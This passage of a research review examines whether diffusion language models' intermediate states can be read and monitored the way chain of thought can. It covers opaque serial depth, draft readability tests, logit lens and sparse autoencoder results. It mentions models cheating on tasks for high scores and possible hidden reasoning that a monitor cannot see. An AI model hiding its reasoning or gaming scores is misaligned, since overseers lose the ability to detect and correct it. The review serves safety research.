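Developers monitor many current language models by reading their chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer. Engels and colleagues point out that signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task to get a high score, often appear only in this text. They expect that decisions about whether capable AI systems are safe to deploy may come to depend on this transparency.

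An autoregressive model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it writes the next token, so a long calculation has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

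For DiffusionGemma, the result depends almost entirely on whether the state between steps counts as interpretable:

| Model | State between denoising steps | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | None | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Not interpretable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps, and Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third as large. The ratios are also approximate because an automatic calculator produced the bounds. The calculator gives the larger Gemma 4 31B a bound of only 13,750, probably because it inflates the 26B model's bound by counting a sorting operation that does not add to the true depth.

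In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for what counts as interpretable that developers can apply before training, using the model's design, training recipe and deployment settings. They urge developers to report the resulting opaque serial depth alongside direct tests of monitoring. Ordinary later training, such as reinforcement learning, doesn't affect this measure, so direct tests are still needed to detect whether such training has made the text less informative.

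### Testing whether the vectors are readable

Engels and colleagues tested the self-conditioning vectors by restricting what the vectors could contain. The model computes each vector from token probabilities, which the researchers edited at every step. They kept either the k most probable tokens at each position or only the tokens above a probability threshold. They left the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

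With k = 8 or a threshold of 0.03, DiffusionGemma performed as well as before on benchmarks of coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Its average performance on these tasks therefore did not depend on the rest of the information in the vectors. Engels and colleagues leave open whether its answers to particular problems do.

This restriction still lets the exact probabilities through. If two words have probabilities of 0.61 and 0.32, those numbers could carry information that neither word does. Rounding the probabilities would test whether the model uses such information.

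The team then tested whether the kept tokens make sense to a reader by comparing them with the finished text on 800 real user prompts. They counted a token as interpretable if the same token, or one with a similar embedding, appeared in the finished text within ten positions of it. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of tokens qualified even in the first steps. With k = 8, many did not, especially late in generation, when the model often gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are arbitrary. Engels and colleagues still treat the uninterpretable tokens as a concern because they can't rule out hidden reasoning in them.

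Common words and punctuation would often meet this criterion by chance, because a comma or "the" occurs within ten positions of almost any point in an English text. Comparing the drafts with finished texts from unrelated prompts would show how much of the 85% is coincidence.

Engels and colleagues also tested how well an AI monitor could infer facts about the reasoning from the finished responses, such as whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Six of the twelve data sets allowed a comparison, and on those the monitor did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. However, the responses covered many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another, as an autoregressive model writes tokens, so the test gives little evidence about reasoning within a single canvas.

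The team warns that these results may not hold for other models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards word embeddings, and larger canvases or heavy reinforcement learning could make future models' intermediate states less readable.

### Drafts that differ from the finished text

Engels and colleagues distinguish "variable transparency", the readability of individual states, from "algorithmic transparency", which is whether people can use those states to reconstruct how the model reached its output. Their evidence on algorithmic transparency comes from case studies.

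In one example, researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. At step 3, the probabilities were split between a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a one-digit answer. At step 4, the leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the explanation and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. The model settled on its answer after the explanation, although the answer comes first in the finished text.

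In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, filled in the following numbers, and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold". The finished text omits a digit that the calculation seems to have used. This interpretation is based on the order in which the tokens appeared. A direct test would be to change the 3 in the draft and check whether the later numbers change.

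The split between 12 and a one-digit answer resembles the two routes in the video model's maze, and uncertainty alone could again produce it. Engels and colleagues compare this kind of split to a search that keeps several candidate sequences, but they found it only where the alternatives differed in spacing, not in meaning.

The order in which a model commits to tokens also gives only a rough account of how it generates text. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded when DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each token. (They describe it as a masked model, although it uses random tokens rather than masks.) The rank correlation between acceptance order and position in the text was 0.43 to 0.60 for prose, code, mathematics and factual questions, where 1 would mean strictly left to right. For structured data it was about zero. On mathematics problems,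 the sampler accepted about 25 tokens at a time on average, and in 380 of 600 generations it later withdrew at least one accepted token. When the sampler accepts tokens together, the drafts don't show which of them influenced the others.

### Reading the inner layers as words

The computation that links two drafts happens inside the network, and the logit lens is a simple way to examine it. It takes an inner layer's activations and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into word scores, as if the network had stopped early. Engels and colleagues struggled to get useful results from it on DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers. They do not know why, and suggest trying a version that learns a separate mapping for each layer.

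Zhou and colleagues had mixed results with the same method. They measured how often a layer's top word matched the word in the finished text. For MDLM, the words matched at most about 8% of the time with the plain lens, but up to 87% of the time when they applied the model's full output layer, including its adjustment for the noise level. They conclude that MDLM's activations are essentially unreadable without the noise level. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise level, because the plain lens also leaves out the rest of the output layer.

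In the larger Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, the plain lens's agreement with the final words peaked at 93% and 100%, though at the last layer and final step the lens nearly reproduces the model's own output. Agreement rose abruptly at layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA, so the lens could not recover the final words until most of the layers had run.

The layers where probes detect a property most accurately may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. In MDLM, linear probes detected sentiment best at layer 8, but Zhou and colleagues changed the text's sentiment more by editing layers 5 to 7 (by 74 percentage points) than by editing layers 9 to 11 (60 points).

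### Dictionaries for masked and visible positions

Sparse autoencoders are another way to examine the inner layers. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained them on two masked models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Activations at a masked position have to represent a prediction, while at a visible position the word is already there, so they trained separate dictionaries for the two kinds of position at six layers of each model. Each dictionary has about 16,000 features.

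Replacing early-layer activations with a reconstruction from only a few features sometimes improved the diffusion models' predictions of masked words. This effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The improvement is surprising because the reconstruction discards information. Some of that information may hinder prediction, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

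Wang and colleagues also added individual features during generation. Their score rewards text that expresses the feature's concept and penalises a loss of fluency. The comparison of Dream with Qwen is especially useful because Dream's developers started from a Qwen model:

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, masked positions | Dream, visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
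| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream scored higher than Qwen at most layers, and neither kind of dictionary was consistently better. But the researchers added the feature to every position at each of 30 denoising steps in Dream, while Qwen generated its text in a single pass. They used the same range of strengths for both, so repetition could explain much of Dream's advantage, and the scores do not show that its features have clearer meanings.

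Like Shabalin and colleagues, the team had a language model name the features and check each name, here by predicting where the feature would be active. In the published examples, the accuracy of these predictions ranges from 100% for a feature labeled as detecting the letters "ht" to 29% for one labeled as detecting the letter "e".

The dictionaries also showed that activations can keep changing after the visible text has stopped changing. On 800 mathematics problems, Dream solved 8% when it filled positions in random order, and 56% or 59% when it started with the positions where it was most confident. With the confidence-based orders, deep-layer features at a position continued to change after the model had fixed the token there, and the drafts don't show this change.

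### Comparison with image models

Both kinds of model predict the finished output at every step, and people can often read that prediction long before generation ends. Researchers can observe when content appears, but they need to intervene to find out what caused it.

The test of DiffusionGemma's vectors is harder to apply to image models. DiffusionGemma already assigns a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary, so the researchers could remove all but a few words and measure the effect. Image models have no such vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders learn a list of features, but someone still has to name them, and Yamamoto and colleagues had to train a separate system to put an image model's activations into words.

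Text models have this advantage only at their inputs and outputs. Between layers, they use continuous vectors as image models do, so researchers need the same probes, dictionaries and edits to interpret them.
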